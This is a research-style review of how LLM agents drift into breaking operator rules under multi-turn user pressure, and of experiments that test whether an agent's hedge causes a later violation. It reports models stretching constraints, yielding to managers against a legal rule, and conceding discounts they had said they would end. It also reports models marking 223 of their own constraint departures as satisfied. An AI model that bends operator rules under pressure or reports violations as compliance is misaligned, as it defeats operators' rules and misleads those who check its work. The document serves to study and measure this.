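Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found a sudden change in one model and almost none in another. Each dialogue starts with a research project brief that lists hard constraints, such as a budget limit. Over the following turns, the user asks for improvements, such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. The user never asks the model to break a constraint, but the improvements make it harder to meet every constraint.

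For two models, a judge scored each of the first five turns using a transcript that ended with that turn. The cutoff also matters for scoring hedges, because a judge given the finished dialogue, like the one Tan and colleagues used in training, may mislabel an innocent early reply as a hedge based on whether a refund followed.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stretched or broke at least one constraint in 16 of 38 dialogues (42.1 percent) at turn 1, 30 (78.9 percent) at turn 2 and 33 (86.8 percent) at turn 5. Its average score for keeping the constraints also fell, with 88 percent of the total drop occurring between turns 1 and 2. GPT-5.4 received the same requests and stretched or broke a constraint in at most 21.1 percent of dialogues at any turn. Neither model showed a similar jump when the user only wrote "Continue".

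If an agent's rule-keeping changes this fast, the hedge and the violation may be only a turn apart, and there is little earlier dialogue to search for a cause. But Kruthof counts a stretched constraint as a failure, and across all seven models in the main test, 91 percent of the failures under pressure scored only one point below the maximum on a five-point scale. The step at turn 2 may therefore show when a model starts to bend the rules, with outright violations coming later or not at all. Some of the change was also gradual, as the proposals became much more complicated at turn 2 and then kept growing, by about half as much again, until turn 5.

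The choice of judge affects these figures. Under pressure, 7.9 percent of GPT-5.4's final proposals failed to meet the constraints when Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and 42.1 percent failed when GPT-5.4 judged its own proposals. Pressure lowered adherence overall with either judge, but a study of when an agent starts to hedge would need to check that its answer doesn't depend on the judge.

Forgetting doesn't explain the failures. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the brief. Every model that had enough room to finish its answer restated at least 80 percent of it correctly. Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that the reasoning of four models still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed. Repeating the rule to the agent may therefore achieve little. The agent's own assurances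 are also poor evidence that it followed the rules. In Kruthof's study, the models' final checklists of constraints covered 229 of their departures, and the models marked 223 of these as satisfied and flagged none as a problem.

### When a compliant answer meets a second challenge

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested something closer to an operator rule. Twelve models each played a purchasing assistant. For orders above $1,000, a regulation in the assistant's instructions favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate, who charged nearly twice as much as the others. An employee asked which supplier to choose, then sent a second message.

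When the second message only asked the assistant to double-check, compliant answers stayed compliant 80 to 100 percent of the time, and the assistant often corrected answers that broke the rule. GLM 4.7 Flash, by contrast, tended to change compliant answers into ones that broke the rule, and it left its existing violations uncorrected.

Models were much less likely to resist a manager's order to take the cheapest supplier. In a condition with a small fine for violations, six models kept 0 to 14 percent of their compliant answers after the order. When the assistant's instructions also said to follow the law regardless of what users requested, the models kept 25 to 100 percent.

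With that extra instruction, compliance that held under pressure in the first turn usually lasted better. The table shows the share of compliant first answers that were followed by another compliant answer after the manager's order in the second turn.

| Model | No pressure in turn 1 | Employee reports a manager's approval in turn 1 | Manager's order citing the budget in turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
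| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 95% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31% | 67% | 85% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 46% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 13% | 28% | 36% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 50% | 0% | 60% |

Okamoto and colleagues attribute this to commitment, meaning that an assistant that has defended its answer once is more likely to defend it again. Some violations also became harder to undo. After a neutral question, Kimi K2.5 corrected 62 percent of the violations it had committed without pressure, but only 20 percent of those it had committed after the employee mentioned a tight budget. If commitment is the cause, a firm refusal in turn 1, unlike a hedge, protects the rule in later turns.

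Selection could produce the same pattern. Suppose that without pressure in turn 1, a quarter of the compliant first answers say firmly that the rule requires a certified supplier, and the rest merely recommend one. If the firm answers always survive a manager's order and the others never do, 25 percent of the compliant answers survive. With pressure in turn 1, only the firm answers comply, so 100 percent survive. The survival rate rises in this example because the early pressure removes the weak answers from the count, not because resisting it makes the model firmer.

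Okamoto and colleagues also warn that a single condition, with about 25 trials, is too small to interpret on its own. Each figure in the table covers a single condition and includes only the trials in which the first answer complied. The reversal for GLM 4.7 Flash and some of the smaller gains could therefore be due to chance.

### Persistent, emotional and real users

In *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tested 1,100 operator rules from 30 industries. A single forbidden request led to a violation in 0.2 to 3.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. When a few permitted requests came first, the range was 0.1 to 7.9 percent. Under adaptive pressure over several turns, violation rates rose to between 25.1 and 84.4 percent. For most of the models, extra turns without pressure made no difference, which matches Kruthof's result for "Continue".

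The highest rates aren't directly comparable with the others, because Varshney and colleagues made up to five attempts to break each rule and counted it as broken if any attempt succeeded. If the attempts were independent, rates of 25.1 and 84.4 percent would mean about 6 and 31 percent per attempt. That increase is still large, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the judge agreed only moderately with human annotators.

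*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gave simulated customers emotions such as frustration, anxiety or relief in ten kinds of service task. Even among the stronger models, rule violations reached about 67 percent in some telehealth conditions and 91 percent in some telecom conditions. These were mostly actions the agent took unnecessarily or without asking for confirmation, so the figures don't show that customers talked the agent into forbidden concessions. The figures also lack a comparison with calm customers on the same tasks, so the violations can't be attributed to emotion.

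Anthropic's account of *Project Vend* (2025) describes concessions to real people. For about a month, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office and dealt with customers over Slack. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and some free goods. When one employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff, the model announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. In SYCON-Bench's terms, the model flipped back to the correct position and then flipped away from it.

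This account confirms that the problem also occurs with real users, and that an agent can recognize a bad concession and still repeat it. It has no turn-by-turn scores or comparison group, so we can't tell from it how often agents concede or whether they hedge first. The agent was told to make a profit and was not forbidden to give discounts, so its concessions were bad business rather than clear violations. The customers also worked for an AI company and may have tested the agent more than ordinary shoppers would.

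### Why a hedge can predict a violation without causing it

Suppose someone scores a large set of service transcripts and finds that violations are more common after a hedge. The hedge may have encouraged the customer to press on, but a weak model or a difficult customer could produce the same correlation.

For example, suppose half of the customers are persistent and half are easygoing, and the two groups differ from their first message onward. With persistent customers, the agent hedges in 60 percent of dialogues and concedes in 50 percent. With easygoing customers, it hedges in 20 percent and concedes in 5 percent. Within each group, it concedes equally often whether or not it has hedged. In the combined transcripts, 39 percent of the dialogues with a hedge end in a violation, compared with 20 percent of the others, even though removing every hedge would prevent no violations.

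Differences of this size are realistic. In SPINE, DeepSeek V4 Pro's collapse rate fell from 92 to 75 percent on the same questions when a weaker language model played the user. Position strength fell after 44 percent of emotional appeals but 22 percent of plain objections. With the same questions and the same instructions for the user, Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed in 97 percent of false-claim dialogues and GPT-5.6 Terra in 65 percent. Pooling transcripts from two such models would make hedges correlate with violations if the model that collapsed more also hedged more. Training logs can have the same problem, because an agent may hedge and concede more often early in training than later.

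The individual question or constraint matters as well. Of the false-claim dialogues in which Claude Sonnet 5 had not collapsed by turn 5, 34 percent collapsed in the next five turns. Of those that lasted to turn 20, only 7 percent collapsed by turn 25. Repeated refusals may have made the model firmer, or the dialogues on its weakest questions may have collapsed earlier. Kruthof also had a second model list failed constraints during the dialogue. The second model listed a constraint in 65 percent of cases if it had listed that constraint at the previous check, and in 50 percent if it had not. An early lapse could have led to the later one, but some constraints may be harder to keep, and the second model may have repeated its own mistakes.

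This kind of correlation distorts some training methods more than others. In the example with two kinds of customer, an exact critic would give the hedge an advantage of zero, because it compares the hedge with the agent's other possible replies to the same messages. The reward calibration that Modecrua and colleagues used relies on correlations with success, so it would penalize hedges for the behaviour of persistent customers.

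Adjusting for how hard the customer pressed can create the opposite error. If she pushes harder in turn 3 because the agent hedged in turn 2, the extra pressure is part of the harm the hedge caused. Comparing only dialogues with equal pressure in turn 3 would leave that harm out of the estimate. To measure it, a researcher has to change the hedge while keeping the model, the customer's instructions and the earlier conversation the same.

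## Tests of whether hedging causes the later violation

To test whether a hedge causes a later violation, a researcher can replace the hedge with a firm refusal and rerun the conversation from there many times. If the agent breaks the rule less often than it does with the hedge in place, the hedge contributed to the violation. This comparison doesn't show how the hedge had its effect.

### Two routes from a hedge to a violation

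In the grinder dialogue, the agent writes "Let me see what I can do" in turn 2. The customer may conclude that the shop makes exceptions and press harder, which we can call the customer route. The sentence also stays in the agent's context, the text that the model reads before each new reply. Through this context route, a model that has already written something accommodating may be more likely to continue that way, even if the customer's next message is no more insistent.

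Hedging may lead to a later violation by changing how the customer replies or by remaining in the model's context. The effect through the customer depends on who the customer is, so simulated dialogues measure it correctly only if the simulated customer reacts as real people do. Researchers can measure the effect through the context using recorded customer messages, without simulating a realistic customer.

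The researcher can separate the two by keeping two copies of the conversation, one for the customer and one for the agent, and editing turn 2 in either copy. The violation rates below are invented, except for the 10 and 50 percent from the simplified refund example.

| | Agent's copy has the refusal | Agent's copy has the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's copy has the refusal | 10% | 18% |
| Customer's copy has the hedge | 30% | 50% |

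Showing the hedge only to the customer adds 20 percentage points to the later violation rate, and leaving it only in the agent's context adds 8. Doing both adds 40, so the remaining 12 points come from the combination. For example, a customer who quotes the hedge may influence the agent more when the hedge is also in the agent's context.

Dialogues with mismatched copies soon become strange. The customer may write "You said you'd see what you could do" to an agent whose copy contains a plain refusal, and the agent may correct her. A researcher can avoid most of this by testing one exchange at a time. To test the context route, the researcher gives the agent the same recorded message, such as "I still want my money back", after each version of turn 2 and counts how often its next turn breaks the rule. To test the customer route, the researcher gives the customer the same conversation with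 each version of turn 2 and compares how hard she presses in her next message. The researcher then gives both sets of messages to an agent with an identical context.

The edit has to cover the whole turn. If the private reasoning in turn 2 contains a plan to look for an exception, and that reasoning stays in the model's context, replacing only the visible sentence leaves the plan in place. The replacement should also match the original in length and sympathy. Alternatively, the researcher can sample many replies from the same point and compare those with and without a hedge. This avoids wording that is foreign to the model, but the two groups may also differ in other ways, such as how often they apologize.

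### Replays with the same luck

A single replay with a refusal may end differently by chance. Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, found a way to remove part of this chance. For each possible next token v, their software takes the model's score ℓ(v), adds random noise ξ(v), and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{token}=\arg\max_v\left[\frac{\ell(v)}{\tau}+\xi(v)\right]$$

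The temperature τ controls how much the noise affects word choice. The software stores the noise by turn, line and position in the line, so it can change one turn and replay the rest of the episode with the original noise. Where the new context resembles the old one, the model tends to choose the same words again, so a different ending is more likely to be caused by the changed turn.

The original outcome minus the replayed outcome estimates the advantage of the original turn. This estimate is correct on average with or without shared noise, but sharing the noise reduces its variance:

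$$\operatorname{Var}(D_{\text{shared}})=(1-\rho)\operatorname{Var}(D_{\text{independent}})$$

Here D is the difference in outcome, and ρ measures how closely the two outcomes move together. In the experiments, ρ averaged 0.57, which leaves 43 percent of the variance.

Surio and colleagues trained agents to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. They checked the credit for 1,036 decisions against 128 rollouts each. GRPO's whole-episode score had the wrong sign for 31.8 percent of the decisions whose true advantage was at least 0.05 in either direction. A single replay reduced this to 21.7 percent with fresh noise and 6.9 percent with shared noise. GRPO's error rate is close to the rate of about a quarter in the simplified refund example.

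The better credit also improved training. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.4 percent accuracy on seven sets of questions with GRPO and 42.7 percent with shared-noise replays, which generated 1.7 times as many tokens. Giving GRPO twice as many attempts per question raised its accuracy to only 38.1 percent.

The method also helped on ALFWorld and WebShop, but none of these tasks has a user who can react to the agent's wording. In a service dialogue, the trainer would also have to control the user simulator's noise, which may be impossible if another company hosts that model. Without that control, the replays would be noisier but still correct on average. When Surio and colleagues made the search tool unreliable by randomly replacing passages, ρ fell to 0.36, but the method still beat independent replays by 1.7 points.

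Shared noise also helps less when a decision has a larger effect. The correlation was 0.72 for decisions with almost no effect and 0.21 for those with an absolute advantage above 0.4. Changing a hedge into a refusal may redirect the whole conversation, and shared noise would then help little. The method also measures the two routes together, because everything after the changed turn can respond to it.

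### Scores that only resemble causal effects

Replays take a lot of compute, so several training methods estimate a turn's importance from the original transcript. Two of them use on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model guides a student model token by token on the student's own attempts. A weight sets how much guidance each turn receives.

In *GraphOPD*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a high weight to steps that combine the results of earlier steps. For example, washing a mug depends on having picked it up. They tested this weighting on ALFWorld's household tasks. They took 10 steps from each of 30 episodes, sampled four alternative actions at each step, and ran each alternative to the end. The researchers treated the resulting change in success as the step's true impact.

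The dependency score had a rank correlation of 0.58 with measured impact, compared with 0.34 for a score based on disagreement between teacher and student. The dependency score is therefore informative, but only 48 percent of the steps it placed in the top 10 percent were also in the top 10 percent by measured impact. The impact measure is rough because, with four replays, the success rate at a step can take only five values. This noise probably lowers the correlation.

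The score would work poorly on hedges. Lin and colleagues build their graph from changes in the environment, such as an object moving, and a hedge like "Let me see what I can do" changes nothing in the shop's database. The agent's earlier order lookup would score highly because the refund call uses the order number it returned, but the hedge would have only the weak link that joins neighbouring steps.

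*ATOD* contains a more striking figure about early turns. Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, weight each turn by

$$w=1-(1-d)(1-h)$$

where d is the disagreement between student and teacher and h is the student's uncertainty, both scaled from 0 to 1 within the episode. For a 1.7-billion-parameter student on ALFWorld, 92 percent of failed episodes had their highest-weight turn in the first fifth of the episode. The share for successful episodes was 56 percent. Tan and colleagues conclude that early decisions often determine failure.

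This weight is not a causal effect. Nobody replaced the early turns and reran the episodes, so the failures might have happened anyway. Tan and colleagues also describe a separate reason the weight favours early turns. By the later turns, the teacher's context is full of the student's mistakes, and the teacher tends to disagree with the student less.

The highest-weight turn came on average 6.7 percent of the way through failed episodes and 21.3 percent of the way through successful ones, but episode length may explain much of this gap. An untrained model that almost never succeeded averaged 50 turns per episode, which suggests that failed episodes run until a limit of about 50. The trained student succeeded in 80 percent of episodes and averaged 22.7 turns overall. If its failures lasted 50 turns, its successes averaged about 16. The highest-weight turn would then fall between the third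 and fourth turn in both cases, so it may come at about the same point whether or not the student fails.

Lin and colleagues' ALFWorld tests give another reason for doubt. Guiding the student at the steps of greatest disagreement was 1.5 to 3.2 points worse than guiding it at random steps. Disagreement was also nearly the same at successful and failed steps, with 84 percent overlap.

### How real customers react

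A hedge could raise a customer's hopes and make her press harder, or she could take it as a sign of goodwill and calm down. Testing this would require randomly giving similar people either a hedge or a refusal and comparing how often each group asks again. Two recent data sets show how real people respond to different agent messages, but neither contains this comparison.

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Here the agent presses and the customer resists, the reverse of the roles in the refund dialogue. Customers resisted in their next message 10.6 percent of the time after a neutral question, 18.9 percent after an attempt to close the sale, 31.9 percent after the agent answered an objection, and 40.3 percent after it offered reassurance.

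The agent probably reassures customers who are already resisting, which would explain why reassurance looks like the worst thing it could write. Transcripts of refund disputes can mislead readers in the same way.

*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) provides the second data set, in which people shopped for shoes with assistants of different styles. People wrote an average of 12.0 words per message to a long-winded expert and 11.7 to a very terse assistant. Negative sentiment was also similar, at 13.4 and 11.9 percent. But 41.3 percent of the conversations with the terse assistant involved refining the request step by step, compared with 31.7 percent with the expert. The style of an agent's messages can therefore change what people ask for next without making them noticeably more annoyed. These assistants had no reason to refuse anything, so people's responses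 to their brevity are weak evidence of how people would react to a blunt refusal.

### How simulated customers differ

Chen also tested whether language models react as the real parents did. At three points in each of 374 conversations, a simulator received the real history and wrote the next customer message. A second model then labelled the real and simulated messages. The table shows how often it labelled each kind as resisting the sale or considering it.

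| Point in the conversation | Resisting, real | Resisting, simulated | Considering, real | Considering, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer later bought | 16.0% | 13.6% | 33.7% | 46.6% |
| Customer never bought | 25.1% | 13.5% | 21.9% | 40.1% |
| After a neutral question | 10.6% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.7% |
| After a sales pitch | 11.8% | 5.6% | 45.3% | 75.2% |
| After an attempt to close | 18.9% | 10.7% | 41.4% | 52.1% |

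The simulated parent wrote "Tell me about it" where a real parent wrote "No need". On a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy, the simulator was 0.40 steps too interested for customers who never bought and 0.09 steps too interested for those who did. A simulator from another company gave nearly the same figures. When Chen told the simulator that it could be bored or impatient, it was 0.10 steps too interested for non-buyers and 0.19 steps not interested enough for buyers. He concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other.

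That conclusion may be too strong. Suppose at some point half of real customers lose interest and leave, while the other half stay interested and buy. Even a perfect simulator has no information about which half a customer belongs to, so its simulated customers would lose interest half the time in both groups. They would then seem too interested compared with the customers who left and too reluctant compared with those who bought, which is the pattern the instructed simulator produced. The instructed simulator's average error over both groups was close to zero. The reactions to sales pitches are stronger evidence of a fault, because they don't depend on sorting customers by what they did later.

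Replacing real customers with simulated ones also changes how often a service agent succeeds. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench with different users. The agent completed 63.6 percent of tasks with real people and 82.4 to 84.4 percent when one of three leading commercial models played the user. With two smaller Qwen models as the user, its completion rate was about 15 percentage points lower than with people. With simulators trained to imitate users, the rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

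Phan and colleagues trained their simulator, also called MIMESIS, on human conversations and users' own accounts of why they wrote each message. They also trained it on 13 difficult behaviours in customer-support scenarios, including gradually changing its demands and making requests that conflict with the company's rules. This makes it closer to a persistent refund customer than most simulators are. Agents trained with it averaged 29.5 points over eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. All nine users in that comparison were simulators, so the result doesn't establish that the trained agents would do better with people.

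A simulator could match the human success rate and still react to hedges differently than humans do. It could press too hard after refusals and too little after hedges, and the two errors could cancel in the overall rate.

### How a wrong reaction becomes a wrong value

Tennenholtz and colleagues describe one way a simulator can completely miss the effect of a hedge. Developers often label finished conversations, for instance with "easily frustrated", and train the simulator to act out a label it receives at the start. But the old agent's messages may have caused the customer's frustration. In the paper's example, one recommendation leads to a purchase 80 percent of the time and another 20 percent of the time. The old agent made each equally often, so half of the recorded conversations carry the label "bought". A new agent that always makes the better recommendation should succeed 80 percent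 of the time, but the simulated customer still buys only half the time.

Suppose real customers press on after 80 percent of hedges and 20 percent of firm refusals. If the old agent hedged half the time and refused firmly the other half, half of the recorded customers pressed on and are labeled "persistent". A simulator that receives this label at the start of each conversation will press on half the time, whatever the new agent writes.

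Suppose also that the agent concedes to half of the customers who press on and never to the others, so hedging affects violations only by changing whether the customer presses on. If the agent hedges in 40 percent of dialogues and a violation scores −1, an exact critic would learn the following values.

| Customers | Press on after a hedge | Press on after a refusal | Violations after a hedge | Violations after a refusal | Advantage of the hedge |
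|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 80% | 20% | 40% | 10% | −0.18 |
| Simulated, with fixed labels | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated, calmed by hedges | 20% | 80% | 10% | 40% | +0.18 |

With the last kind of customer, training would encourage the agent to hedge. If part of hedging's effect on the later violation came through the agent's own context, the critic would still learn that part, because it doesn't depend on the customer's reaction.

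In experiments by Tennenholtz and colleagues, training a simulator on labels taken from finished conversations made it wordier and more negative than real people. With an unfamiliar terse assistant, it wrote 25.4 words per message, more than twice as many as real people, and expressed negative feelings in 26.8 percent of cases, compared with 11.9 percent for real people. A better version received the assistant's instructions and updated the customer's state after each message, using only the conversation so far. It wrote 11.8 words per message and was negative in 12.2 percent of cases. For a refund customer, the equivalent would be to fix her patience and goal at the start and let her frustration depend on what the agent writes.

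### The missing experiment

The experiment that would answer the question is fairly simple. A researcher collects dialogues in which a persistent customer wants something forbidden and the agent hedges. The software restores the dialogue and the database to the moment before the hedge, which Nakash and colleagues have shown to be possible in τ-bench. The agent's turn then takes one of three forms:

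- **Hedge:** "I'm sorry it broke while you were away. Let me see what I can do."
- **Plain refusal:** "I'm sorry it broke while you were away. I can't refund it after 14 days."
- **Refusal with an alternative:** "I'm sorry it broke while you were away. I can't refund it after 14 days, but I can arrange a free repair."

From there, the same agent and the same simulated customer continue the conversation to the end, and the researcher counts forbidden refunds and promises. The version with a repair helps show whether customers stop pressing because the agent was clear or because it offered them something. If violations fall only when the agent offers the repair, a penalty that only turns hedges into plain refusals would do little to reduce violations.

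The number of replays depends on the size of the effect. For violation rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, each version needs about

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

replays. Telling a violation rate of 50 percent from one of 40 percent takes about 385 replays per version, or 1,155 for all three. A drop from 50 to 10 percent, as in the simplified refund example, would show up with 17. For a well-trained agent whose rate falls from 2 to 1 percent, the figure is about 2,300. Sharing the noise between replays could reduce the 385 to about 165 pairs if the correlation were as high as in the search experiments, though it may well be lower.

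Five replays of each version from 77 dialogues would cover more customers and more rules than 385 replays of each version from one dialogue, which would give a result that applies only to that dialogue. Replays of the same dialogue tend to resemble one another, so the researcher should compare the versions within each dialogue and then average over dialogues. The researcher should also repeat the whole experiment with several customer simulators, because if hedging raises violations with one and lowers them with another, neither result is a safe basis for training.

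Only a study with people can settle how real customers react. The researcher could show each of several hundred customers one of the three replies at random and record whether they ask again. A single exchange is enough, so no one has to sit through a long dispute. Chen points out that participants who play an assigned role never really decide whether to give up, because their instructions determine it. The customers would therefore need money of their own at stake, and any who received the hedge would need a clear answer soon afterwards.
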